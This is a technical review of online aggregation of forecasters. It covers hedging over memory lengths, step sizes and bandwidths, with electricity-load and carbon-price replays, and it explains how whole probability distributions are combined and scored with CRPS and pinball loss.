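A forecaster that learns from past data must discount older data at some rate. A short memory lets it adapt quickly but makes it react to noise, while a long memory makes it more stable but slower to adapt. The best memory length depends on how often and how far conditions will shift, which nobody knows in advance. Running copies with different memory lengths as experts, and weighting their forecasts by past performance, avoids having to guess. The same method works for other settings, including aversion to loss, which has its own section below.

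### Two smoothers and a jump

Exponential smoothing is about the simplest forecaster with a memory setting. It moves its forecast a fixed fraction $a$ of the way towards each new outcome:

$$f_{t+1}=f_t+a\,(y_t-f_t).$$

The memory length is roughly $1/a$ observations, which is about ten for a slow smoother with $a=0.1$ and fewer than two for a fast one with $a=0.6$.

Suppose a series alternates between 105 and 95 for 20 days and then between 135 and 125, and that both smoothers have settled into the rhythm before day 1. While nothing changes, the slow smoother misses by 5.26 every day and the fast one by 7.14, because the fast one chases yesterday's outcome and the series always swings back. Their squared losses are 27.7 and 51.0. The aggregate starts day 1 with equal weights and uses exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.005. Around the jump on day 21, the numbers are:

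| Day | Outcome | Slow forecast | Fast forecast | Slow loss | Fast loss | Weight on fast | Aggregate | Aggregate's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95 | 100.3 | 102.1 | 28 | 51 | 0.10 | 100.4 | 30 |
| 21 | 135 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 1,243 | 1,380 | 0.09 | 99.6 | 1,255 |
| 22 | 125 | 103.3 | 120.1 | 472 | 24 | 0.05 | 104.1 | 439 |
| 23 | 135 | 105.4 | 123.1 | 874 | 143 | 0.32 | 111.0 | 575 |
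| 24 | 125 | 108.4 | 130.2 | 276 | 27 | 0.95 | 129.1 | 17 |
| 25 | 135 | 110.1 | 127.1 | 622 | 63 | 0.98 | 126.8 | 67 |
| 26 | 125 | 112.5 | 131.8 | 155 | 47 | 1.00 | 131.8 | 46 |

From day 21 to day 26, the slow smoother has a total loss of 3,643, the fast one 1,682 and the aggregate 2,399. The aggregate falls behind the fast smoother on days 22 and 23, before the weights have shifted toward the fast smoother. On day 21 no weights would have helped much, since both forecasts were below 100.

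Switching back to the slow smoother takes longer. It is again the better of the two from about day 39, but its losses after the jump were so large that plain exponential weights don't return to it until after day 150. Fixed share would shorten this delay.

Choosing a compromise between the two factors also requires knowing in advance how often jumps of this size will come. The best single factor is about 0.4 if they come every 50 days and about 0.12 if they come every 1,000 days.

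### Correcting the forecasts at many speeds

To deal with shared errors like the one on day 21, MELO, the method that Wang and colleagues built on top of ML-Poly, corrects the forecasts before aggregating them. In each round, the forecaster

1. collects the forecasts $z_1,\dots,z_M$ of $M$ raw models, which may stay frozen;
2. computes a corrected forecast $w_0+w_1z_1+\dots+w_Mz_M$ for each of several forgetting factors $\gamma$;
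3. puts the raw and the corrected forecasts into one pool and combines them with ML-Poly;
4. updates all the coefficients and weights once the outcome arrives.

The coefficients in step 2 come from a least-squares regression of past outcomes on past forecasts. The latest error has weight 1, the one before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. The memory length is $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 20 days for $\gamma=0.95$ and about 5,000 days for $\gamma=0.9998$.

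These coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to one, so a corrected forecast can lie outside the range of the raw ones. The constant $w_0$ can correct for a sudden drop in demand that affects every model alike. The raw forecasts stay in the pool in case the corrections only add noise.

### Why the best memory is a square root

Wang and colleagues compare the aggregate's total squared loss with two benchmarks. One is the best raw model. The other is any sequence of coefficient vectors $u_1,\dots,u_T$, which may change from day to day. Let $d=M+1$ be the number of coefficients, $K$ the number of memory lengths in the grid, and

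$$P=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert$$

the total distance that the coefficients travel. Leaving out logarithmic and starting terms, the bound is

$$L_T(\hat y)\le\min\Big\{\min_j L_T(z_j),\; L_T(u)+\min_{h}\Big(\frac{C_1dT}{h}+C_2hP\Big)\Big\}+C_3\sqrt{(M+K)T},$$

where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ depend on the range of the data and the coefficients.

The term $dT/h$ is the error from having a short memory. A regression with memory $h$ estimates $d$ coefficients from roughly $h$ observations, which adds an error of order $d/h$ in each of the $T$ rounds. The term $hP$ is the error from adapting slowly. When the ideal coefficients move, the regression keeps averaging over outdated observations for about $h$ rounds, so this error grows with both the memory and the distance moved.

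The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

$$h^*=\sqrt{\frac{C_1\,dT}{C_2\,P}}.$$

If the coefficients move four times as much, the best memory is half as long. With eight coefficients, 746 days and both constants set to one for illustration, the best memory is about 100 days when the movement $P$ is 0.6 and about 50 days when it is 2.4. If the coefficients never move, the longest memory is best.

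The last term of the bound is the extra loss from using ML-Poly. It applies whichever benchmark is lower, so corrections that turn out to be useless can add only a limited amount to the loss.

The theorem assumes that the regression coefficients stay bounded, which forgetting alone does not ensure. In the replay below, Wang and colleagues found that the norm of the coefficients, excluding the constant, never exceeded 1.69. The theorem also covers a slightly different procedure from the one in their experiments, where they added a small stabilising term to the regressions and did not clip extreme forecasts.

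### Why a few memory lengths are enough

Nobody can compute $h^*$ in advance, because $P$ depends on future changes, but the memory only has to be roughly right. If it is too long or too short by a factor of $c$, the sum of the two terms is multiplied by $(c+1/c)/2$, which is 1.25 for $c=2$ and about 5 for $c=10$.

Since only the ratio matters, the memory lengths should grow by a constant factor, forming a *geometric* grid. Doubling from 20 days gives 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 5,120, which is nine experts, and ten more would extend the range a thousandfold. Any ideal memory between 20 and 5,120 days is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of one of the nine, so the sum is at most about 6% above its minimum. A grid in steps of 20 days would need 250 experts to reach 5,000, and those at the long end would be nearly redundant, since memories of 4,980 and 5,000 days behave almost identically.

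Wang and colleagues use a finer grid than this, with 15 memories from 20 to 5,000 days, each about 1.5 times the one before, and a sixteenth expert with unlimited memory. With seven raw models, the pool grows from 7 to 23 experts, which multiplies the ML-Poly term by 1.8. They also show that near-duplicates increase the bound by less than this if the benchmark is the average of several neighbouring memories instead of a single one, because the pool size in the bound is then divided by the number of neighbours. When five memories are about equally good, for example, the bound for 23 experts is no larger than it would be for 4.6.

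### A replay through the French lockdown

Wang and colleagues tested MELO on the average daily electricity load of France from January 2019 to mid-January 2021. The seven raw models ranged from "same as yesterday" and a linear regression to boosted trees and neural networks. Wang and colleagues trained them on data from 2012 to 2018 and then froze them. No method in the table received any information about the lockdown. The root mean squared errors, in megawatts, were:

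| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown (249 days) | All 746 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Poly on raw forecasts | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
| Best single memory in hindsight | 657.9 | 1,168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
| Best memory for each period in hindsight | 656.2 | 998.8 | 573.6 | 662.8 |
| ML-Poly on corrected forecasts | 653.9 | 1,073.6 | 584.1 | 673.2 |
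| MELO | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the forecasts rather than from combining several memory lengths. Correction with a single well-chosen memory length lowers the error from 1,004.0 to 687.5 megawatts, and MELO lowers it by only another 31.7. This further reduction is not statistically significant over the whole period (95% interval −2.5 to 56.7), although it is significant before and during the lockdown.

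In January 2019, nobody could have known which memory would turn out best. The other finite memories on the grid had errors of up to 751.4, and the expert that never forgets had an error of 1,163.2. The hedge therefore reduced the error by between 5% and 13% for a forecaster who would otherwise have picked one of the finite memories, and by far more for one who would have used all past data equally.

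On the nominal scale, the best memory was about 1,000 days before the lockdown, 44 days during it and 3,400 days afterwards. (The stabilising term makes the real memories somewhat different.) During the lockdown, ML-Poly put 44% of the weight on corrections with memories below 100 days. The weight of the five more elaborate raw models fell from 41% to 2%, while that of "same as yesterday" rose from 0.5% to nearly 10%. Because it hedged, MELO still had a larger error over those 56 days than the best single memory for the lockdown (1,086.1 against 998.8).

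MELO's advantage over plain aggregation might be smaller in practice, because an operator would probably have retrained the raw models instead of leaving them frozen. Wang and colleagues also tried TabICL, a pre-trained model for tabular data, giving it all past observations each day. Its error was 1,036.2, so more data alone did not solve the problem. With a daily index of government restrictions as an extra input, its error fell to 723.4. Adding the forecast with this index to MELO's pool lowered MELO's error to 621.1, and using it in the regressions as well lowered the error to 601.9.

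All methods received the actual temperatures, so their errors are lower than they would be in live forecasting. The corrections reduced the error by only 4% in 2018, an ordinary year that Wang and colleagues used to set the stabilising term.

MELO's gains over plain ML-Poly fell to only 0.30% on a dataset of weather station temperatures and 0.24% on one of food delivery times. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the raw models, which made nearly the same errors on each of these datasets. The average correlations were 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.43 for the French models.

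This is probably only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated the French replay with every possible subset of the seven models, and the corrections helped most when the pool held only one raw model, cutting the error by 568 megawatts on average. A regression with a constant term can correct a single model that has drifted, even without any diversity in the pool. The weather test covered only one month, so there may have been little drift to correct.

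### Averaging forecasts or averaging variances

A *Kalman filter* has a memory setting of a different kind. In load forecasting, it typically treats the load as a weighted sum of known effects $x_t$, such as temperature and day of the week, with coefficients that drift at random:

$$y_t=\theta_t^\top x_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\nu_t.$$

The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and the drift $\nu_t$ has covariance matrix $Q$. After each outcome, the filter moves its estimate of the coefficients towards values that would have predicted that outcome better. It moves the estimate further when $Q$ is larger relative to $\sigma^2$. With a single coefficient and $x_t=1$, the filter converges to exponential smoothing. A ratio $Q/\sigma^2$ of 0.011 gives the slow smoother from the example, and a ratio of 0.9 gives the fast one.

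The obvious way to hedge is to run a separate filter for each $Q$ and average their forecasts, as the winners of the post-COVID competition did with seven settings. Abélès, de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2024), in *Adaptive Time Series Forecasting with Markovian Variance Switching*, average the matrices $Q$ instead and run one main filter with the result. In each round, the forecaster

1. goes back a few rounds to the main filter's earlier estimate and reruns the filter from there once for each candidate $Q$;
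2. scores each candidate by the probability density it gave to the latest outcome;
3. updates the candidates' weights with exponential weights and a sharing step;
4. averages the candidate matrices with these weights and updates the main filter with the average.

The smoother example shows why this might help. On day 25 the slow smoother is still at 110, so returning to it would cause large errors even though the series has become steady again. A single smoother can instead use the factor 0.6 from day 21 to day 24 to move its estimate to the new level, then switch to 0.1 to keep its forecasts steady. It forecasts 127.1 for day 25.

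Abélès and colleagues first simulated series of 1,000 rounds that switched between two known values of $Q$. In one typical setting, the mean squared error was 2.52 when they averaged the forecasts and 1.92 when they averaged the matrices, compared with 1.80 for a filter that knew the correct $Q$ in every round. Averaging the matrices was better than averaging the forecasts in all six settings they tried. However, a filter with $Q$ fixed halfway between the two values also did well. Its error was 1.99 in the same setting, and it was slightly better than the adaptive method in two of the six. The simulated series spent about half their time at each value, which suits a fixed $Q$ halfway between them.

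They then forecast French load in 2021 and 2022 for the first ten half-hours of the day. The slow $Q$ came from data for 2012 to 2019 and the fast one from 2020. Averaging the matrices beat averaging the forecasts in six of the ten half-hours and was worse by less than 5 megawatts in the other four. Its mean error across the ten was 834 megawatts, compared with 849 for averaging the forecasts and 844 for the fixed compromise. Nearly all of its advantage over averaging the forecasts came from three half-hours. It beat both the slow and the fast filter in every half-hour. Abélès and colleagues also prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{ST\log T}$ against a sequence with $S$ switches, but it applies to a version that draws one $Q$ at random in each round, not to the averaging version they tested.

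Wang and colleagues found some evidence for instead using a single forecaster that adjusts its own speed. They compared MELO with three Kalman filters of this type, using ML-Poly to combine each filter with the same seven raw models. The overall errors were 680.5, 708.7 and 722.8 megawatts, all significantly above MELO's 655.8. The filter with an error of 708.7 mixes five speeds internally and issues a single forecast. It responded promptly to the lockdown, raising its probability for a faster speed from 20% on 14 March 2020 to 53% on 17 March. Wang and colleagues suspect that the internal mixing left ML-Poly with too few distinct forecasts to combine. Used alone, this filter had an error of 690.5 megawatts, which was not significantly worse than MELO's.

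The two results are compatible because the methods differ in much more than where they average. Sharing one estimate seems most useful when the same model keeps switching between calm and turbulent periods. Keeping the forecasts separate lets the aggregator combine them with forecasts from quite different models.

### Step sizes for prediction intervals

The memory dilemma also arises for forecasters that issue an interval, such as one meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the interval after every outcome. In a simple version, the interval is a point forecast plus or minus a threshold. If $\alpha$ is the target share of misses and $s$ is the step size, the threshold rises by $s(1-\alpha)$ after a miss and falls by $s\alpha$ after a hit. For $\alpha=0.1$, one miss raises the threshold as much as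 nine hits lower it, so the threshold stops drifting when one outcome in ten falls outside the interval.

With a large step, the interval width changes sharply after every miss, while a small step can leave the intervals too narrow for a long time after the series becomes more volatile. Jun and Ohn prove for a smoothed version of ACI that the average miss rate over $T$ rounds differs from the target by at most $(R/s+2)/T$, where $s$ is the step and $R$ is the largest possible error. If $R=10$ and $T=1{,}000$, a step of 1 guarantees a miss rate within about 1.2 percentage points of the target, but a step of 0.01 gives a bound of about 100 points, which any miss rate would satisfy. Even when the average is on target, the intervals can be much too wide in some weeks and much too narrow in others.

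AgACI, which Zaffran and colleagues proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022), runs one copy of ACI for each step size in a grid, then aggregates the lower and upper ends of the intervals separately. The loss for each end is the *pinball loss*, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other and is lowest on average at the desired quantile. ACI sometimes issues an infinite interval, so AgACI replaces infinite ends with a fixed finite value before averaging. Zaffran and colleagues found that different aggregation rules gave similar results, and they used BOA. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), which describes an R package for these methods, and *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) follow them in this choice.

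Gibbs and Candès developed their own version, DtACI, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Each copy of ACI adjusts its target miss rate instead of a threshold. DtACI averages these rates, using exponential weights with a fixed-share step, and builds a single interval from the result. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) gives the pseudocode. Gibbs and Candès argue that AgACI gives more influence to the distant past and so adapts less over time. They also prove bounds for DtACI over any local stretch of time, which AgACI lacks.

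*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) again uses a geometric grid, running both methods with nine step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.256. DtACI also needs a window length $L$, which sets the learning rate of the weights and the fraction $1/(2L)$ that the sharing step redistributes each round. This fraction is 0.5% with $L=100$ and 0.05% with $L=1{,}000$. A poor choice of $L$ should do less harm than a poor step size, because each copy keeps adapting on its own and a bad $L$ only delays the choice among them.

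### When the experts are Bayesian learners

Jun and Ohn generalise the approach to learners that maintain a probability distribution over their parameters instead of a single estimate. Such a learner needs a prior distribution, a learning rate and often a family of simple distributions to approximate the exact answer. Jun and Ohn run one learner for each combination of these choices and output the weighted mixture of the learners' distributions.

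The regret depends on how the forecaster scores a distribution $q$. One option is the mean loss, $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$, which leads to the usual regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for $K$ learners and bounded losses. The other is the *annealed loss*,

$$-\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-\gamma\ell}\big],$$

which gives a constant bound of $\ln K/\gamma$. (Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate of the weights, not a forgetting factor.) For eight learners and 6,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ is about 112 and $\ln K$ about 2.

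The constant bound follows from the previous section's argument for mixable losses, because the annealed loss of a mixture is exactly $-\frac1\gamma\ln\sum_i w_ie^{-\gamma\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the annealed loss of learner $i$. The argument therefore works for any underlying loss, even one that is not mixable. But the annealed loss is never higher than the mean loss, so a small regret in the annealed loss does not imply a small regret in the mean loss. Jun and Ohn therefore recommend the annealed loss for forecasters who care about the whole predictive distribution, and the mean loss for those who care about an average such as the expected pinball loss.

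The two scores can rank the same learners differently. For example, under squared error with $\gamma=1$, two learners may have central forecasts that both miss by 2, one with a variance of 0.01 and the other with a variance of 1. Their mean losses are 4.01 and 5, which favour the confident learner, but their annealed losses are 3.93 and 1.88, which favour the uncertain one. In a small simulation by Jun and Ohn, outcomes clustered at random around 2 and −2. The aggregate soon became far too confident with the mean loss but kept a wide distribution with the annealed loss.

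For prediction intervals, they combine eight smoothed copies of ACI using the mean loss. In a simulation of 6,000 rounds, in which the noise scale changed every 1,500, the combination's coverage stayed closer to the 90% target than DtACI's when the noise had frequent extreme values. The difference was smaller with normally distributed noise.

Jun and Ohn's other application is *Gaussian process regression*, which fits smooth curves and has a bandwidth that sets how quickly a curve can bend. The best bandwidth depends on the unknown smoothness of the true curve. They use a doubling grid with about $\log_2T$ bandwidths and score the learners by the density they gave to each outcome. This takes 10 learners for 1,000 rounds, with a regret of at most $\ln10\approx2.3$, and 20 learners for a million rounds, with a regret of at most 3.0. This regret is small enough that the aggregate learns at nearly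 the best possible rate for any degree of smoothness.

In a simulation where the true curve changed every 1,000 rounds, the weights moved to a different bandwidth after each change. The learners differed in bandwidth and noise level, but all of them used only the last 250 observations, so the aggregate could not adjust its memory length.

### What the grid costs

Running more experts in parallel usually increases computation more than regret. For squared error on $[0,1]$, the best constant bound from the previous section is $\tfrac12\ln N$, or 1.1 for a grid of nine values of one setting. Hedging over two settings with nine values each takes 81 experts, which doubles the bound to 2.2 but requires nine times as much computation. ML-Poly's bound would triple, because it grows with $\sqrt N$.

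A regression on a handful of forecasts takes almost no time to update, so running several copies adds little computation. Wang and colleagues ran all 746 days with 23 experts in under ten seconds on a desktop computer. Nine copies of a large neural network would need much more computation if each had to be trained separately.

Running a small pool of settings can take less computation than careful tuning. Lambert, Hamrouche and de Vilmarest (2023), in *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models*, wanted forecasts for 1,344 French substations. Their model adds up smooth effects of weather and calendar, and a Kalman filter adapts the size of each effect. Finding good variances for the filter took 1.6 days for 78 substations on a 36-core machine, so doing it for all 1,344 would have taken about 28 days.

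Instead, they took complete models from nine randomly chosen substations, applied all nine to every other substation, and let ML-Poly find the weights. They chose the number nine on data from 2019, when larger pools brought little further improvement. On 69 substations for which they also had individually tuned models, the median errors, as a percentage of the average load, were:

| Method | 2020 outside the first lockdown | First lockdown | 2021 |
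|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned model | 5.36 | 7.50 | 5.22 |
| Nine borrowed models with ML-Poly | 5.36 | 6.91 | 5.41 |

The borrowed models were as good as the tuned ones in ordinary times, better in the lockdown and slightly worse in 2021. Across all 1,344 substations, the aggregate had a slightly lower median error than the best borrowed model in hindsight, except during the lockdown, when the aggregate's error was 6.37% and the best model's was 5.98%. The lockdown period lasted eight weeks, which left little time for the weights to shift toward the right model.

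## How are whole probability distributions combined?

A forecast of the whole distribution is more useful than a single number because users need different quantiles, depending on what forecasting too high or too low costs them. Suppose a grid operator must book generating capacity for tomorrow, and each megawatt short costs €9 while each unused megawatt costs €1. Booking one more megawatt saves €9 if the load exceeds the amount already booked, and wastes €1 otherwise. It pays to add megawatts until the load has a 90% chance of staying below the total, so the operator needs the 0.9 quantile. A trader whose two costs are equal needs the median.

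### Scoring a quantile

The *pinball loss* scores a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $p$ against the outcome $y$:

$$\ell_p(q,y)=\begin{cases}p\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-p)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

If the forecast of the 0.9 quantile is 110, a load of 120 gives a loss of 9 and a load of 100 gives a loss of 1. These are the operator's costs divided by ten. By the same argument as for the operator's costs, the true $p$-quantile has the lowest expected loss. At $p=0.5$, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

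### Scoring a distribution

A distribution forecast gives, for every value $x$, the probability $F(x)$ that the outcome will be at most $x$. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares this curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx.$$

Suppose a forecast gives loads of 90 and 120 a probability of one half each, so that $F$ equals 0.5 between them. If the load is 100, $F$ is off by 0.5 between 90 and 120, and the CRPS is $30\times0.5^2=7.5$. If the load is 130, $F$ is also off by 1 between 120 and 130, which raises the CRPS to 17.5. A forecast that puts all its probability on one number has a CRPS equal to its absolute error, so a forecast of 105 would score 5 and 25 in the two cases.

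The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all levels:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\ell_p\big(F^{-1}(p),y\big)\,dp,$$

where $F^{-1}(p)$ is the $p$-quantile. To see why, take the part of the CRPS below the outcome, where the integrand is $F(x)^2=\int_0^{F(x)}2p\,dp$. Swapping the order of integration gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^{y}F(x)^2dx=2\int_0^1p\,\max\big(y-F^{-1}(p),0\big)\,dp,$$

which is the first branch of the pinball loss. The part above the outcome gives the second branch in the same way. In the example with a load of 100, the levels below one half (quantile 90) contribute 1.25 to the integral of the pinball loss and the levels above it (quantile 120) contribute 2.5. Twice their sum is again 7.5. In practice, forecasters often report a grid of quantiles, such as 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, and average the pinball losses over that grid.

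### Three ways to average

Let the experts issue distributions $F_i$ with densities $f_i$. The three usual ways to combine them are:

- Averaging probabilities, $F(x)=\sum_iw_iF_i(x)$, which gives the *linear pool*.
- Averaging quantiles, $F^{-1}(p)=\sum_iw_iF_i^{-1}(p)$.
- Averaging log densities and rescaling, $f(x)\propto\prod_if_i(x)^{w_i}$, which gives the *logarithmic pool*. For a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, this means averaging the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

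Suppose two experts with equal weights issue normal distributions centred on 90 and 120, both with a standard deviation of 10. The linear pool has a variance of $100+225$, where 100 is each expert's own variance and 225 is the variance between their centres. The experts' quantiles are $90+10z$ and $120+10z$, where $z$ is the standard normal quantile. Averaging them gives $105+10z$, a normal distribution centred on 105 that still has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the two log densities gives $-(x-105)^2/200$ plus a constant, which is the same normal distribution.

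| Average of | Centre | Standard deviation | Central 90% interval | CRPS if load is 105 | CRPS if load is 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 105 | 18.0 | 77.2 to 132.8 | 5.2 | 15.5 |
| Quantiles | 105 | 10 | 88.6 to 121.4 | 2.3 | 19.4 |
| Log densities | 105 | 10 | 88.6 to 121.4 | 2.3 | 19.4 |

The linear pool has two peaks here, and a load near 105 is less likely under it than a load near 90 or 120. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out that averaging the quantiles of normal distributions always gives another normal distribution.

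The last two methods give different results when the experts' distributions have different widths. If the standard deviations are 5 and 15, averaging quantiles still gives a centre of 105 and a standard deviation of 10. The logarithmic pool gives a centre of 93 and a standard deviation of 6.7, because it gives more weight to the more confident expert.

The same preference appears in forecasts of single events. If one expert gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%, the linear pool gives about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. Neyman and Roughgarden defend the lower figure in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*. They argue that a calibrated expert who says 0.1% must have strong evidence, whereas 50% reflects no evidence either way.

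### Which average suits which experts?

At every $x$, $F(x)$ is a forecast of a yes-or-no event, namely that the outcome is at most $x$, and the CRPS adds up the squared errors of all these forecasts. The identity for squared error from the first section therefore carries over to the linear pool:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\sum_iw_i\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F_i,y)-D,\qquad D=\sum_iw_i\int\big(F_i(x)-F(x)\big)^2dx.$$

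*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) proves this for a family of losses that includes the CRPS. The gain $D$ depends only on how much the experts disagree. It is 4.7 for the two normal distributions and 7.5 for experts who forecast the single numbers 90 and 120, whatever the load turns out to be. When the load was 130, averaging those two numbers gave no gain in absolute error, but a forecast that gives each number a probability of one half does give a gain in CRPS.

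The linear pool exaggerates its own uncertainty. Krüger calls a forecast "realistic" if its average loss matches the loss that the forecast itself implies. When realistic experts disagree, the linear pool's implied loss is $D$ above the experts' average loss and its actual loss is $D$ below it, so on average the pool overstates its loss by $2D$. Krüger shows that averaging the quantiles of realistic experts also gives an underconfident forecast under mild conditions, but its implied loss is smaller than the linear pool's. Neither method preserves full calibration, in which outcomes follow the stated distribution whenever the forecaster issues it.

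The extra width is useful if the experts are overconfident. According to *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023), averaging the quantiles of distributions that are too narrow can give another that is too narrow. The paper proposes a compromise between the two methods. A large disagreement between experts can also be a sign of overconfidence. Two experts whose errors really have a standard deviation of 10 can't typically be more than 20 apart, so if the centres in the example were 30 apart every day, at least one expert would be overconfident.

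*Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) cites two comparisons in which averaging quantiles tended to beat the linear pool. According to *Forecast combinations*, one of these, by Busetti, found that quantile averaging also beat the logarithmic pool when the experts had large biases. Forecasters can also correct the linear pool after averaging. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes several methods that transform the averaged probabilities, including the beta-transformed linear pool.

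### A constant regret bound for the CRPS

The squared error of a probability forecast is mixable at rates up to 2, which is why its regret has a bound that does not grow with time. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Integral Mixability*, prove that an average of mixable losses is mixable at the same rate if the forecaster aggregates separately at each point. If all outcomes lie between $a$ and $b$, the CRPS is $b-a$ times an average of squared errors, so it is mixable at rate $2/(b-a)$. The regret towards the best of $N$ experts is then at most

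$$\frac{b-a}{2}\ln N.$$

With 21 experts and loads that range over 100 units, the bound is 152, or 0.017 per hour over a year of hourly forecasts. It grows with the range, so it is useless for unbounded outcomes.

V'yugin and Trunov (2021), in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, give the forecast that achieves this bound:

$$F(x)=\frac12-\frac14\ln\frac{\sum_iw_ie^{-2F_i(x)^2}}{\sum_iw_ie^{-2(1-F_i(x))^2}}.$$

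The linear pool also has a constant bound, but it needs a quarter of the learning rate, and its bound is four times as large. In a simulation where the best of three experts changed abruptly, the two methods had nearly the same total loss without a sharing step (a relative loss of 0.984 for the formula and 1 for the linear pool). When V'yugin and Trunov added this step, redistributing 0.1% of the weight in each round, the losses fell to 0.542 for the formula and 0.869 for the linear pool. The formula's higher learning rate probably explains most of this difference, since it lets the weights adjust to a change sooner.

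They also ran a replay on hourly electricity loads from the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition, with about five years for training and one for testing. Their 21 experts modelled how load depends on temperature. One expert used all the data, four covered one season each, and sixteen covered one season and one quarter of the day. Fading an expert's confidence gradually to zero outside its own domain worked better than switching experts on and off abruptly. The formula was always slightly better than the linear pool. The test was fairly easy because the forecasts looked only one hour ahead and used the current temperature as the temperature forecast.

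A harder benchmark is the best fixed linear pool in hindsight. Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, spread the weight over all possible mixtures of the experts instead of over the experts themselves. Their regret is at most

$$\frac{(b-a)(N-1)}{2}\ln T$$

plus a constant. This grows very slowly with time but in proportion to the number of experts. For five models, a temperature range of 50°C and 730 daily forecasts, the main term alone comes to 0.9°C per forecast, which is a lot for a temperature forecast. They tested the method on temperatures over India in 2024 and 2025, adding a neural network that had learned from 2019 to 2022 how to mix the weather models. This gave the online rule one expert that knew the models' past error patterns, and Dhanuka and colleagues report better results than with existing methods.

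### A separate weight for each quantile level

All the methods so far give an expert a single weight for its whole distribution. But one expert may be good at the lower tail and another at the upper. Berrisch and Ziel (2021), in *CRPS Learning*, let the weights depend on the quantile level:

$$F^{-1}(p)=\sum_iw_i(p)\,F_i^{-1}(p).$$

Because the CRPS averages pinball losses across quantile levels, the forecaster can lower it by choosing weights separately for each level. The best level-specific weights can't be worse than the best constant weights for averaging quantiles, and they are strictly better if the ideal weights vary with the level.

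In one of their simulations, the outcomes have a standard normal distribution. One expert always forecasts a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and the other always forecasts one with mean 3 and variance 4. No constant weights produce the right distribution, but separate weights for each percentile can match it exactly, with the first expert's weight rising from 0.40 at the 1% level to 0.84 at the 99% level.

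In each round, the forecaster

1. averages the experts' quantiles at each of the 99 levels with that level's weights;
2. sorts the results from lowest to highest;
3. computes the pinball pseudo-losses at each level once the outcome arrives;
4. updates each level's weights with BOA;
5. smooths each expert's weights across neighbouring levels.

Sorting is necessary because using separate weights at each level can put the quantiles in the wrong order. With the two normal distributions centred on 90 and 120, a forecaster who trusted only the second expert at the 50% level and only the first at the 60% level would issue 120 for the 50% quantile and 92.5 for the 60% quantile. Sorting never increases the total pinball loss.

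Step 3 uses the gradient trick, with a slope of $-p$ if the outcome is at or above the aggregate quantile and $1-p$ if it is below. At the 5% level, a little weight moves towards experts with higher quantiles on most days. On the rare day when the outcome falls below the aggregate, the push in the other direction is 19 times as strong. A single outcome therefore carries little information about the tails, and smoothing helps by combining information from neighbouring levels. With very strong smoothing, the weights become the same at every level. The forecaster chooses the degree of smoothing during the run, using past losses.

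Like absolute error, the pinball loss is not mixable, so the constant regret bound for the CRPS does not apply when each quantile level is combined separately. Berrisch and Ziel use BOA because its guarantee against the best mixture requires only a convex loss. Apart from a very slowly growing factor, its average regret per round against that mixture shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$. Against the best single expert at each level, it shrinks like $\ln N/T$, but only if the outcome's density stays above some positive minimum wherever it is not zero.

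### A replay on carbon prices

Berrisch and Ziel tested the method on daily prices from January 2013 to December 2020 for European emission allowances, the permits companies need to emit carbon dioxide. The five experts were exponential smoothing, a quantile regression and three financial models in which volatility changes over time. Each expert learned from the latest 250 days, which left 1,841 days for testing. The table shows how much each rule's average CRPS differs from that of the equal-weight average of the quantiles, in ten-thousandths of the logarithm of the price. Negative numbers are better, and the brackets hold p-values from a test of whether the rule beats the equal-weight average.

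| Rule, with gradient trick | One weight per expert | Separate weights | Separate weights, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOA | −0.118 (0.146) | −0.170 (0.055) | −0.182 (0.039) |
| ML-Poly | −0.090 (0.218) | −0.141 (0.112) | −0.160 (0.065) |
| Exponential weights | −0.049 (0.305) | −0.089 (0.175) | −0.107 (0.121) |

The order is the same for all three rules, which supports using separate weights and smoothing. But the gains are tiny. If the price typically moves by 3% a day, a good forecast has a CRPS of about 170 on this scale, so an improvement of 0.182 is roughly 0.1%. The statistical evidence is also weak, since only three of the 28 combinations of rule and weighting that Berrisch and Ziel tried had a p-value below 0.05. Those tests compare each rule with the equal-weight average, so they don't show whether separate weights are significantly better than constant ones.

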